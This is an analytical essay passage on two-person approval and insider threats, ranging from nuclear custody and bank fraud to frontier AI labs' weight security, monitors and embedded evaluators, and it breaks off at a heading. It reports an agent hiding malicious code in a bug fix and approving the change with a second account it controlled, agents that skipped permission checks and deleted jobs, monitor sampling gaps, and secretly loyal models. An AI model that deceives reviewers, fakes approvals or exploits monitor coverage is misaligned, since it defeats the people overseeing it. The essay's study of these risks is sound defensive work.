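### Leniency for the first to confess

Rewards for reporting do little to persuade people who have already joined in. Jerry Whitworth apparently wrote anonymously to the FBI offering to expose the Walker ring, but wanted immunity first. An organisation that wants such people to come forward has to offer them some protection from punishment.

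Competition authorities give cartel members a reason to confess first. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company that confesses to price-fixing before an investigation begins, provided it meets certain conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The increase is good evidence that conspirators respond to the offer, but weaker evidence that fewer companies fix prices, since nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden.

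Offering leniency to the first custodian who confesses works mainly through distrust. Suppose two custodians have each made $100,000 from a theft, exposure would cost each of them $1 million, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone else will expose them. Staying silent is worth $50,000 on average. Without leniency, confessing costs the full $1 million, so neither confesses. With leniency, the first to confess returns the money and loses nothing more. Silence still looks better unless one of them thinks the chance that the other will confess is more than about 5 percent. Custodians who have known each other for years may be confident that the chance is lower, so leniency probably works best alongside rotation.

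It can also produce false accusations. A guilty custodian who confesses first may exaggerate the partner's role, and one with a grudge may invent it. If collusion is rare, even a low rate of false accusation can produce more false accusations than true confessions. Suppose that one of 1,000 pairs of custodians is colluding in any year and has a 50 percent chance of confessing, while 0.5 percent of honest pairs produce a false accusation each year. Ten years would bring about five true confessions and 50 false accusations. An organisation should therefore treat a confession as a reason to look for records. Chris Ward was prosecuted as a suspected insider in the Northern Bank robbery, but the records turned out not to support the case.

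Leniency also tempts people to start a conspiracy and then turn in their recruits, so the European Commission denies immunity to any company that coerced others into a cartel.

### A different kind of third watcher

Adding a third custodian from the same shift helps very little. But in the common-cause formula, a third custodian who has nothing in common with the other two would lower the probability of joint failure from 0.00108 to about 0.00001. Real outsiders fall between these two cases.

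Under Russia's three-person rule for warheads, according to Moon, a supervisor monitors the two people who do the work. Because the supervisor has a different task, all three should be less likely to lose concentration over the same procedure. But they belong to the same directorate and may well live in the same town. In the mid-1990s, low pay also gave them a shared incentive. Russian television later reported that officers at these sites had earned no more than $70 a month.

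A second Russian precaution, which relies less on individual alertness, is to keep groups of custodians apart. When American officials helped design buildings for transferring warheads to and from trains, they could not understand why the 12th Main Directorate wanted bulletproof glass inside the operations centre. The glass separated the railcar crews from the site's own guards, even while they exchanged custody documents, because both groups had the same clearances and the directorate wanted to prevent them from colluding. The separation between organisations goes back further. Podvig (2025) traces the directorate to 1958, when it took charge of warheads in storage, while early Soviet ballistic missiles stood on duty without them. Anyone planning to misuse a missile would have needed help from a second organisation, but the missiles also took longer to arm.

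Much of this comes from what Russian officers told their American visitors. In *The Security of Russia's Nuclear Arsenal*, Ball (2012) warns against accepting such assurances uncritically, specifically those of Igor Valynkin, who led the directorate.

Outsiders can also find weaknesses that insiders would not think to test. In January 2001 a Russian delegation visited the US Navy's base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to watch its access procedures, and two of the visitors secretly swapped identity badges. The contractor checking photographs let both through. When the Russians revealed the trick, guards drew machine guns. The contractor was reprimanded, and the Navy never invited the Russian directorate back to its nuclear bases. That reaction gave other visitors a reason not to report the faults they found.

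### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Computers can use digital signatures to check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with a single key for the root zone, the top level of the system. Anyone who stole this key and had some further access could forge addresses convincingly.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony to use the key, and at least three of the site's seven crypto officers must attend. The officers are volunteers from the internet community in various countries who don't work for ICANN. Each has a physical key to a safe-deposit box containing a smart card that helps unlock the device. ICANN staff control the rooms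 and the safes, so neither group can proceed alone.

There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven volunteers, so corrupting enough of them is possible. But the conspirators would come from different employers and countries, would see each other only occasionally, and would still need help from several staff members. Everyone at a ceremony follows a published script on camera, and anyone can watch. No theft of the root key has come to light, but with so few custodians and ceremonies, that is weak evidence that the arrangement is secure.

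Getting everyone into the room is difficult. In February 2020 a jammed safe in California delayed a key-signing ceremony for several days. Two months later the pandemic stopped most of the volunteers from travelling, so some sent their keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. The staff temporarily held both halves of the system, and the independent check that volunteers normally provided in person depended on people watching the video. ICANN also prepared nine months of signatures instead of three, so it would have to do this less often.

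### The refusal aboard B-59

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The submarine's crew had been suffering from heat and foul air, and had lost contact with Moscow.

In the best-known version of what followed, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. The political officer agreed, but the launch needed a third person's consent, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade and happened to be travelling on B-59. He held the same rank as Savitsky and had responsibilities beyond this submarine.

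The evidence for a vote is thin. The story rests largely on Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who recalled decades later that Savitsky had angrily ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Other submariners from the same group doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov is not known to have claimed a veto. In a talk in 1997, he said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their cannon nearby. A captain might have dived and fired back, thinking he was under attack.

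The rule itself is also unclear. Moscow's formal orders apparently reserved the decision to the leadership, but some captains remembered being given looser spoken advice before they sailed. If three officers did have to agree aboard B-59, that was only because Arkhipov was there.

B-59 is therefore poor evidence for a three-person rule. It is somewhat better evidence for having someone of equal standing present, since even in Orlov's account Savitsky talked to Arkhipov before deciding. But Arkhipov was breathing the same bad air and had no more news from Moscow than anyone else, so another person in his place might have reached the same wrong conclusion as the captain.

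### Limits that apply even when everyone agrees

None of these measures helps once every approver has agreed to do wrong or believed the same lie. The remaining defence is to restrict what a full set of approvals can achieve.

A quota limits how much corrupt custodians can take before they are caught. Suppose the custodians of a store can release at most 1 percent of it a day, and an outside reviewer has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing that something is wrong. A fully corrupt team would take about 20 percent of the contents on average, whereas without the quota it could take everything on the first night. A quota also reduces the bribe a corrupt custodian can afford to offer a colleague, so a smaller reward is enough to outbid it.

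The cap has to be beyond the custodians' control. Punjab National Bank had a limit of 2.5 million rupees, but Shetty was able to exceed it. The guarantees outstanding when the fraud collapsed had taken 150 messages over four months. Under the limit, they would have taken about 26,000, or more than 200 a day. Quotas also do little to protect small but useful secrets. John Walker needed to hand over only a month's cipher settings to let the Soviet Union read a month of messages.

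A delay between approval and execution can protect something indivisible, such as control of Bybit's wallet, which a quota cannot. Most organisations will want an emergency override because some work is urgent. An insider could falsely claim an emergency to use it, so the override should require approval from someone outside the usual group, and every use should trigger a review.

Quotas and delays depend on someone checking. That person should have no stake in the result and should read a log that the custodians cannot edit. Roderick Ramsay kept the records of the documents he was helping to steal, and Punjab National Bank's regional office certified a branch whose reports it had mostly not received. In ACFE's survey, frauds lasted half as long in organizations that used surprise audits. This difference was larger than for rotation or leave, but it is just as unclear whether the audits caused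 it. Surprise checks also have to be kept secret from the people being tested. At Y-12, the guards learned the order of the mock attacks beforehand.

Reviewers get bored too, particularly when nearly every entry is innocent. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see and recording how many they catch. An organisation could likewise plant fake violations in its logs. If reviewers found 60 of 100, it could estimate how often they miss obvious violations, but not how often they miss those a clever insider has disguised. The planted entries take time to prepare and waste some of the reviewers' effort. Reviewers also become insiders of a sort, so they should see who opened which file and when, but not the file itself.

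## Two-person control over powerful AI models

AI companies use two-person approval mainly to protect model weights. But a custodian of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could also do serious harm by changing its training, removing its safeguards or using an unreleased version. A second approver can check some of these acts much more easily than others.

### What a custodian could do

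*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes what a malicious employee might achieve. An employee who copies the weights puts the model beyond the developer's control, and whoever receives them can train the model to stop refusing requests. Corrupting training data or code could also sabotage later models, since companies use their models to help build the next ones. Some staff can also use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters and which safety teams need for testing.

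Employees also get new models first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Some models never leave the company. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

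| Act | What a second person can approve | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Each request for access | Copies in data centres that other companies own |
| Changing the training | Each change to code or data | A harmful change can look like ordinary work |
| Removing safeguards | Each change of settings | One setting may control several safeguards |
| Using an unreleased model | Who gets access | Nobody can approve every request to the model |

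A two-person rule works best for copying the weights. Few people need to do it, each request is a separate event, and a stolen copy is almost impossible to get back, so a short delay is justified. Training is harder to protect because a colleague can review each change to the code but may not recognise one that does harm only in combination with others.

In everyday use, a second person can approve only the decision to grant someone access. After that, Anthropic relies on AI monitors that read some of the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog rud.is, reports that one monitor reads all the output from common agent tools when the model reasons at length. Another, which also covers the requests, checks 25 percent of the impactful actions by common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of most other tool-use traffic. About 50 cases a week reach a human reviewer.

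If the sampling is random, an employee who made 100 improper requests in the thinly covered traffic would have an 18 percent chance of the monitor reading at least one. At the 25 percent rate, the chance would be 94 percent after ten requests, though in either case the monitor might misjudge what it read.

### What the companies have promised

The version history of Anthropic's policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan to end permanent access to model weights. Employees who needed the weights would receive temporary access after giving a reason, confirming with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization among the security controls the company adopted with the release of Claude Opus 4.

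According to rud.is, two-party approval was still one of ten controls on the model weights in August 2026. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten from the public version of its report and did not identify which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

Another of the ten measures limits how fast data can leave the network, which slows a theft even if both approvers are part of it. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and a thief can get 20 gigabytes a day past the limit without attracting attention, copying the weights would take 100 days.

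In 2024, OpenAI also described a rule requiring several parties to approve access to the storage that held its sensitive research weights, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", as Delaney and colleagues quote it. The policy also requires extra security during development for models at or near its "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never releases them. The newsletter attacksurfaceai objects in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that the details of that security are vague or missing.

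Google DeepMind's framework covers high-stakes internal uses of AI, but the passage Delaney and colleagues cite is about a model that might undermine human control, not two employees who approve each other's requests. Anthropic has published more detail than the other two companies, which is probably one reason most of the known gaps are Anthropic's.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

In August 2026, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the 2025 definitions, under which a "basic" insider had no access to the systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" insider had permanent access or could request temporary access. Anyone who could request access therefore counted as sophisticated, however ordinary their skills. The two-person rule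 thus applied to insiders whom Anthropic did not promise to stop.

Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion the same month it released Opus 4. In February 2026, the company explained that defending against sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

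The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. Even malicious employees with the greatest possible access should then get no significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe, and the controls should bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic does promise to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap at that stage, whatever its competitors do.

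A developer can have some defence against a threat that its commitment leaves out. Two-party approval, for example, would probably stop many employees who act alone. Anthropic also maintains that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and admitting this is more useful than making a promise it could not keep.

#### People at the cloud companies

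An approval rule inside Anthropic cannot stop someone who can access the machines without that approval. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that an executive at one of these companies could have staff extract Claude's weights, and that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage.

Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the same protections in the cloud as elsewhere. Anthropic's staff also argued that the threat was out of scope because people at the cloud companies counted as insiders. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under this reading, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

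They were partly arguing about different things, since a technician may have physical access to a machine without permission to read what is on it. Physical access matters more for a two-person rule, because someone who can take the weights directly needs no approval and no partner. Even Habryka thought there was only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

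### RAND's security levels

Companies and their critics often measure the security of model weights against a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2024. Higher levels correspond to more capable attackers. A system at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. A system at level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and one at level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions.

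attacksurfaceai puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. It credits Anthropic with at least one level 4 measure, a rule that only approved programs can run, and with progress on limiting outgoing data. But level 3 is supposed to cover insiders. If Anthropic cannot yet promise to stop the employees with the most access, even level 3 seems generous on that point.

Nothing has clearly replaced RAND's scale. Anthropic has stopped organising its industry recommendations around its own AI Safety Levels and now asks developers to argue that their systems are safe. It still uses RAND's level 4 as a rough target for some of the most dangerous capabilities.

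The closest thing to a practical test is Anthropic's attempt to run some of its work under extreme security. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a small-scale trial with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and physical controls. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase by more than four months to focus on more basic improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

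By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The trial did not focus on physical controls, so it provides little evidence about locked rooms and paired entry. The NSA had trouble with those controls and was still leaving server racks unlocked three years after Snowden's leaks.

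The company's second project is a prototype meant to detect tampering by checking whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. If it works reliably, it could reveal that someone had swapped the model even if no colleague noticed. It would not reveal harmful training that took place before the company approved those weights.

### Confidential evidence for regulators

In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed that developers give regulators evidence about their insider defences in a confidential annex. California and New York already require large developers to describe their plans for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for those plans. The European Union's code of practice asks the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats.

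The annex would cover what an insider could do with a model, why someone might turn against the company and what opportunities they would have. Among other things, a developer would report:

- approximately how many people could use internal models, retrain them or reach the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable;
- how many could use versions with reduced safety filters;
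- how it vets staff, and how many people it had flagged as a concern, where privacy law allows;
- whether sensitive operations need approval from several people;
- whether staff could report in confidence that someone was trying to coerce them.

Developers would normally report every three months. If a new model or an incident undermined the earlier case for safety, they would have 14 days to update it.

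Confidentiality makes sense because a public list of weak points would help future thieves. It also leaves the regulator as the only outsider who can judge the evidence. Delaney and colleagues concede that the system depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

The proposal includes tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service, but it does not separately list two employees working together. A company could truthfully report that two people approve every request even if the second always agrees. Figures on how often second approvers refuse and how long they take to decide would be more informative. If most approvals took 20 seconds, the regulator would have reason to doubt that anyone was reading the requests.

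### What might make both approvers fail

#### Money

Many AI employees own part of the company they protect. attacksurfaceai cites reports that OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025. About 600 people sold $6.6 billion worth, an average of $11 million each.

When both approvers own shares in the company, they have the same financial incentives. A theft of the weights could destroy much of the value of their shares, so both have a good reason to stop one, and a thief would have to offer a larger bribe to an approver who is already rich. But both also have a reason to keep quiet about a lapse that has caused no visible harm, because publicising it could lower the share price and fixing it quietly would not. Shared equity therefore probably makes the two-person rule more effective against theft but makes approvers less likely to report smaller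 breaches.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that partly separates oversight from financial interest. Fortune (October 2026) reported that a company held by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. But a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but according to thezvi, who thought it should do so next time, it had not asked for one of the August 2026 report.

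Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, normally approve those reports together. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks other companies are already creating. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone there. An ordinary second approver who is paid in shares would fail the financial test. The rule on relationships does not cover friendship, although a friend may also be reluctant to refuse a request.

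#### Mission and competition

Approvers can also share a sincere reason to hurry. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but it gives a custodian who believes it a principled reason to let a colleague skip a slow check in the last week before a release. The second approver probably joined the company for similar reasons and may well agree.

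This would be shared drift of the kind Diane Vaughan found at NASA, where people sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. Replacing one approver with another employee would do little to prevent it, since the company hires people who believe in its mission.

#### Close teams and secrecy

None of the three companies is known to publish how often a second approver turns down a colleague, so outsiders can't estimate how strongly the two approvers' decisions are correlated. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could steal the weights or help someone else steal them. But those who remain are more likely to work together every day, which makes it harder for the company to pair approvers who don't know each other.

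Secrecy about results creates a similar problem. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Keeping the group with access small lowers the chance of a leak, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice if a member misuses the findings or if the restrictions are weakening.

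A two-person rule protects a finding less well than it protects a file of weights. The company can require two people to open the document, but once they have read it, either of them can explain the idea to someone else without the other's approval. The model that produced the finding might also produce it again for someone with access, so the company has to control requests to the model as well as copies of the document.

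#### Shared tools

From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting at Anthropic turned off the filters that block dangerous biology requests on the models that outside contractors used to supply human feedback. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with these models. According to rud.is, the same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught, so someone checking that record would have found nothing unusual.

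A later search of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. Anthropic admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Punjab National Bank's inspectors had a similar blind spot because they trusted a ledger that omitted the fraudulent guarantees. A second person reading the same record would not have helped either organisation.

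AI agents can also supply a false second approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access and their safeguards removed. In ten runs, the agents acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change.

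A system that only counts accounts would accept two approvals from one person who controls two accounts. Gokulnath Shetty allegedly did much the same at Punjab National Bank with two passwords. An employee directing AI agents could do it faster and on a larger scale. Hardware keys, which Anthropic requires for some access, make this harder because each approval needs a physical device. They work only if each person keeps their own key and reads what they are approving, since all three signers at Bybit had their own devices and still approved the theft.

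By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything" (Anthropic, 2026). An AI monitor has no friendships with staff and no pay at stake, so it should fail in different ways from a human colleague. But if one model reads all the records, a trick that fools it once may work everywhere. Some of the people it monitors may also be able to retrain it or change its settings, so the company would need to deny them access to the monitor and its logs.

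### Whether AI custodians have colluded

No publicly known case involves two AI custodians agreeing to break the rule that one should check the other. The closest cases involve contractors, a borrowed badge and unmonitored AI agents.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They used the models outside their assigned work and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but none of them had access to the weights. According to The Next Web, an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which cut off access within 90 minutes. It is unclear from public accounts whether the contractors planned it together, and none of them was responsible for approving another's requests.

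SiliconANGLE (2026) described a group that gained access to Mythos that month using a contractor employee's credentials and information from a data breach at another company. This may be the same incident, but the accounts differ on how the users got in.

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury later convicted him. According to the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, making it look as if he was at work. The indictment does not accuse the colleague of knowing about the theft. The colleague may have thought it was a small favour, much as the soldiers who did not report Clyde Conrad assumed he was only making money on the side.

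The third case shows how much one employee can do without a human partner. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. No colleague or monitor had raised the alarm before the company noticed the missing jobs.

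The absence of known collusion is only mildly reassuring. Two-person rules for model weights are a few years old at most, companies publish incidents selectively, and two insiders who approve each other's work might leave a record that looks normal.

### When a small group needs few helpers

The plots at Malmstrom, in the Army and at Punjab National Bank all needed people who went along or kept quiet. Anyone trying to seize power has always depended on soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if advanced AI can do that work, the few people who control it may no longer need many others to agree.

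Davidson and colleagues worry about three routes. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model that others then adopt, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. Company executives and senior technical staff are among the people best placed to do these things, and some of them would normally serve as approvers under a two-person rule.

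The more helpers a plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6 percent for a plan that needs 100 people and 77 percent for one that needs five.

Human helpers have arguably been a weaker safeguard than this suggests. At Malmstrom, dozens of missile officers took part in the cheating or knew about it, and none reported it. When people share reasons for silence, adding more of them lowers a plot's chance of success much less than the calculation implies. But the officers were tolerating cheating on a test, and many would presumably have refused to take part in a coup. Large plots also mean more people who might talk to an outsider, as Barbara Walker did when she went to the FBI.

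AI systems could also refuse illegal orders. Developers can train models to do this, and a model that refuses consistently would do so in every copy, which no human workforce has ever managed. This protection depends on who controls the training. A custodian who can retrain the model or use a helpful-only version can remove the refusal from every copy. A model secretly loyal to the custodian would be worse, because it would behave normally for everyone else.

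Probably the strongest objection for now is that a small group would still have to overcome rival companies and governments, which would also have powerful AI, and keep its own data centres running. This objection weakens if one developer gets far ahead and keeps its best system to itself. Anthropic thinks that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. A change to a model's training that now takes many researchers might then take very few, and a two-person rule would offer little protection if those few were also the approvers.

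Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, setting firm rules against using AI to seize power, and giving several independent groups access to powerful systems. Anthropic's recommendation to restrict even the chief executive addresses the same danger. To enforce that restriction, a company would need at least one approver whom the chief executive could not dismiss, overrule or lock out of the system.

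## Inspectors stationed inside banks and AI companies

A bank's chief executive cannot dismiss outside bank examiners or lock them out. At the largest US banks, some examiners work on site all year, and AI companies have begun to copy this arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and compared them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations a month later. The comparison makes oversight of the AI companies sound stronger than it is, because their evaluators lack most of the examiners' powers. Even with those powers, resident examiners have a mixed record.

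### How resident examiners work

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that oversees national banks, supervise most of the largest US banks. Examiners typically visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, they meet managers regularly, read internal risk reports and examine some units more closely.

By law, bank examiners can demand a bank's records and question its officers, and their agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove executives. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. A bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes an examiner, but it can change regulators by switching to another type of charter, which is a known weakness. Examiners may not borrow from a bank they examine, with exceptions such as credit cards and a mortgage on their own home. Their findings are confidential, so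 the public seldom learns of them.

Daily contact with bank staff weakens an examiner's independence. An examiner depends on the staff to explain complicated trades, and friendly examiners probably get faster and fuller answers. After a year of shared meetings, a harsh finding embarrasses people the examiner knows. Some examiners also hope to work for a bank one day, since banks pay more.

Stationing many inspectors inside a bank is not enough to ensure good oversight. In May 2012 The New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked inside JPMorgan Chase. That year traders in the bank's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion. Journalists reported on the traders' huge positions before any regulator publicly drew attention to them.

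The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had spotted risks in that office years earlier and planned examinations that never took place. The New York Fed had reassigned many of the supervisors in a 2011 reorganisation and lost much of what they knew about the office. The reassignments therefore made the failure worse, and examiners growing too close to the bank had little to do with it.

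### The Beim review

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had done so little to prevent the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people there and reported the results in *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). One interviewee said of colleagues stationed at a bank: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

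Beim found that examiners were too accommodating to the banks and afraid to contradict their own bosses. Findings passed through layers of managers who wanted a consensus, and each layer could soften them. Rotating examiners between banks doesn't address the second problem, because they keep the same bosses.

About two dozen interviews cannot show how often this happened or which losses bolder examiners would have prevented. But the interviewees were describing their own workplace to a reviewer invited by its president, and they had little reason to make it look worse than it was. The report became public only in 2011, when the commission investigating the financial crisis released it.

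### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts, and the New York Fed brought in specialists. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who began examining Goldman Sachs in November 2011. Over the following months she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

In one recording, Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team planned to challenge Goldman about it, but did so only mildly. Afterwards a colleague worried that Goldman might take their questions as criticism and disclose less in future. That worry was reasonable, because an examiner who relies on voluntary disclosure has to limit hard questions. The legal right to demand records is therefore very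 important.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, about seven months after hiring her.

The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not because she had raised concerns about a bank, and it rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it did have procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In an earlier recording, a supervisor had told Segarra that the issue was not her knowledge or her assessments but how others perceived her. Both sides can use that remark, since getting on with colleagues is part of the job, but an agency that dismisses people for being abrasive will end up with agreeable examiners.

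Segarra sued in 2013. A federal judge dismissed the case because the law protects such whistleblowers only when they report breaches of laws or regulations, and the Fed's guidance on conflicts was neither. An appeals court agreed in 2015. No court examined why the New York Fed fired her, and the recordings are better evidence of its timid culture than of its motive. The other examiners on the team, who heard many of the same conversations, are not known to have helped make any of this public.

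### Rules on moving and leaving

Since the end of 2005, senior examiners have had to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. The Federal Reserve extended this rule to more of its examiners in 2016. The heads of large-bank teams generally leave those posts after about five years. In 2014 the OCC announced plans to strengthen its rotation of examiners and to move some of them out of the banks' offices.

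A case from the same year showed a limit of such rules. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed for Goldman and obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the Fed. The documents concerned a bank that Bansal had once helped supervise and that Goldman was now advising. Bansal had not joined the bank he used to examine, but his friendship with Gross was still useful to his new employer. Goldman noticed the documents after Bansal shared them and reported them to the regulators. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and Goldman paid New York State $50 million.

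A regulator's move to a private job is not always a sign of capture. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks seem to want people who understand tough rules, since we would expect the opposite pattern if they hired regulators mainly to reward leniency.

### Does distance make inspectors stricter?

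The best evidence on changing inspectors comes from US state-chartered banks, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared how federal and state supervisors treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervisors, which suggests that some had previously gone unreported.

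Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap partly to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study is good evidence for bringing in a second institution, but much weaker evidence for replacing one examiner with another from the same office.

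The evidence on individual inspectors comes from other industries. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied thousands of audits of factory working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The study adjusted for many characteristics of the factories, which makes improved conditions a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

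Supervising banks from a distance also has drawbacks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) reports that after the OCC closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash to their owners, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. If closeness mainly produced capture, the closures should have made these banks safer. Nearby supervisors apparently knew things that distant ones missed, or at least worried the banks more.

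These findings are compatible if familiarity makes inspectors better at recognising problems but less willing to report them. In an invented example, a newcomer recognises 30 percent of problems and reports 90 percent of those. After two years the same person recognises 60 percent and reports 80 percent, and after seven years recognises 70 percent and reports half. The share of all problems that the inspector reports rises from 27 percent to 48 percent, then falls to 35 percent. With these figures, moving everyone after six months would be worse than never moving anyone. Nobody has measured how these rates change over time for bank examiners or AI company inspectors.

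### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that much of the evidence about its safety work is too sensitive to publish, so it would let outsiders see it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

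METR had already started work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. This took about 28 weeks of one person's time. JPMorgan's 110 examiners would have done the same amount of work in less than two working days, though JPMorgan is a far bigger company than Anthropic.

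#### What METR found

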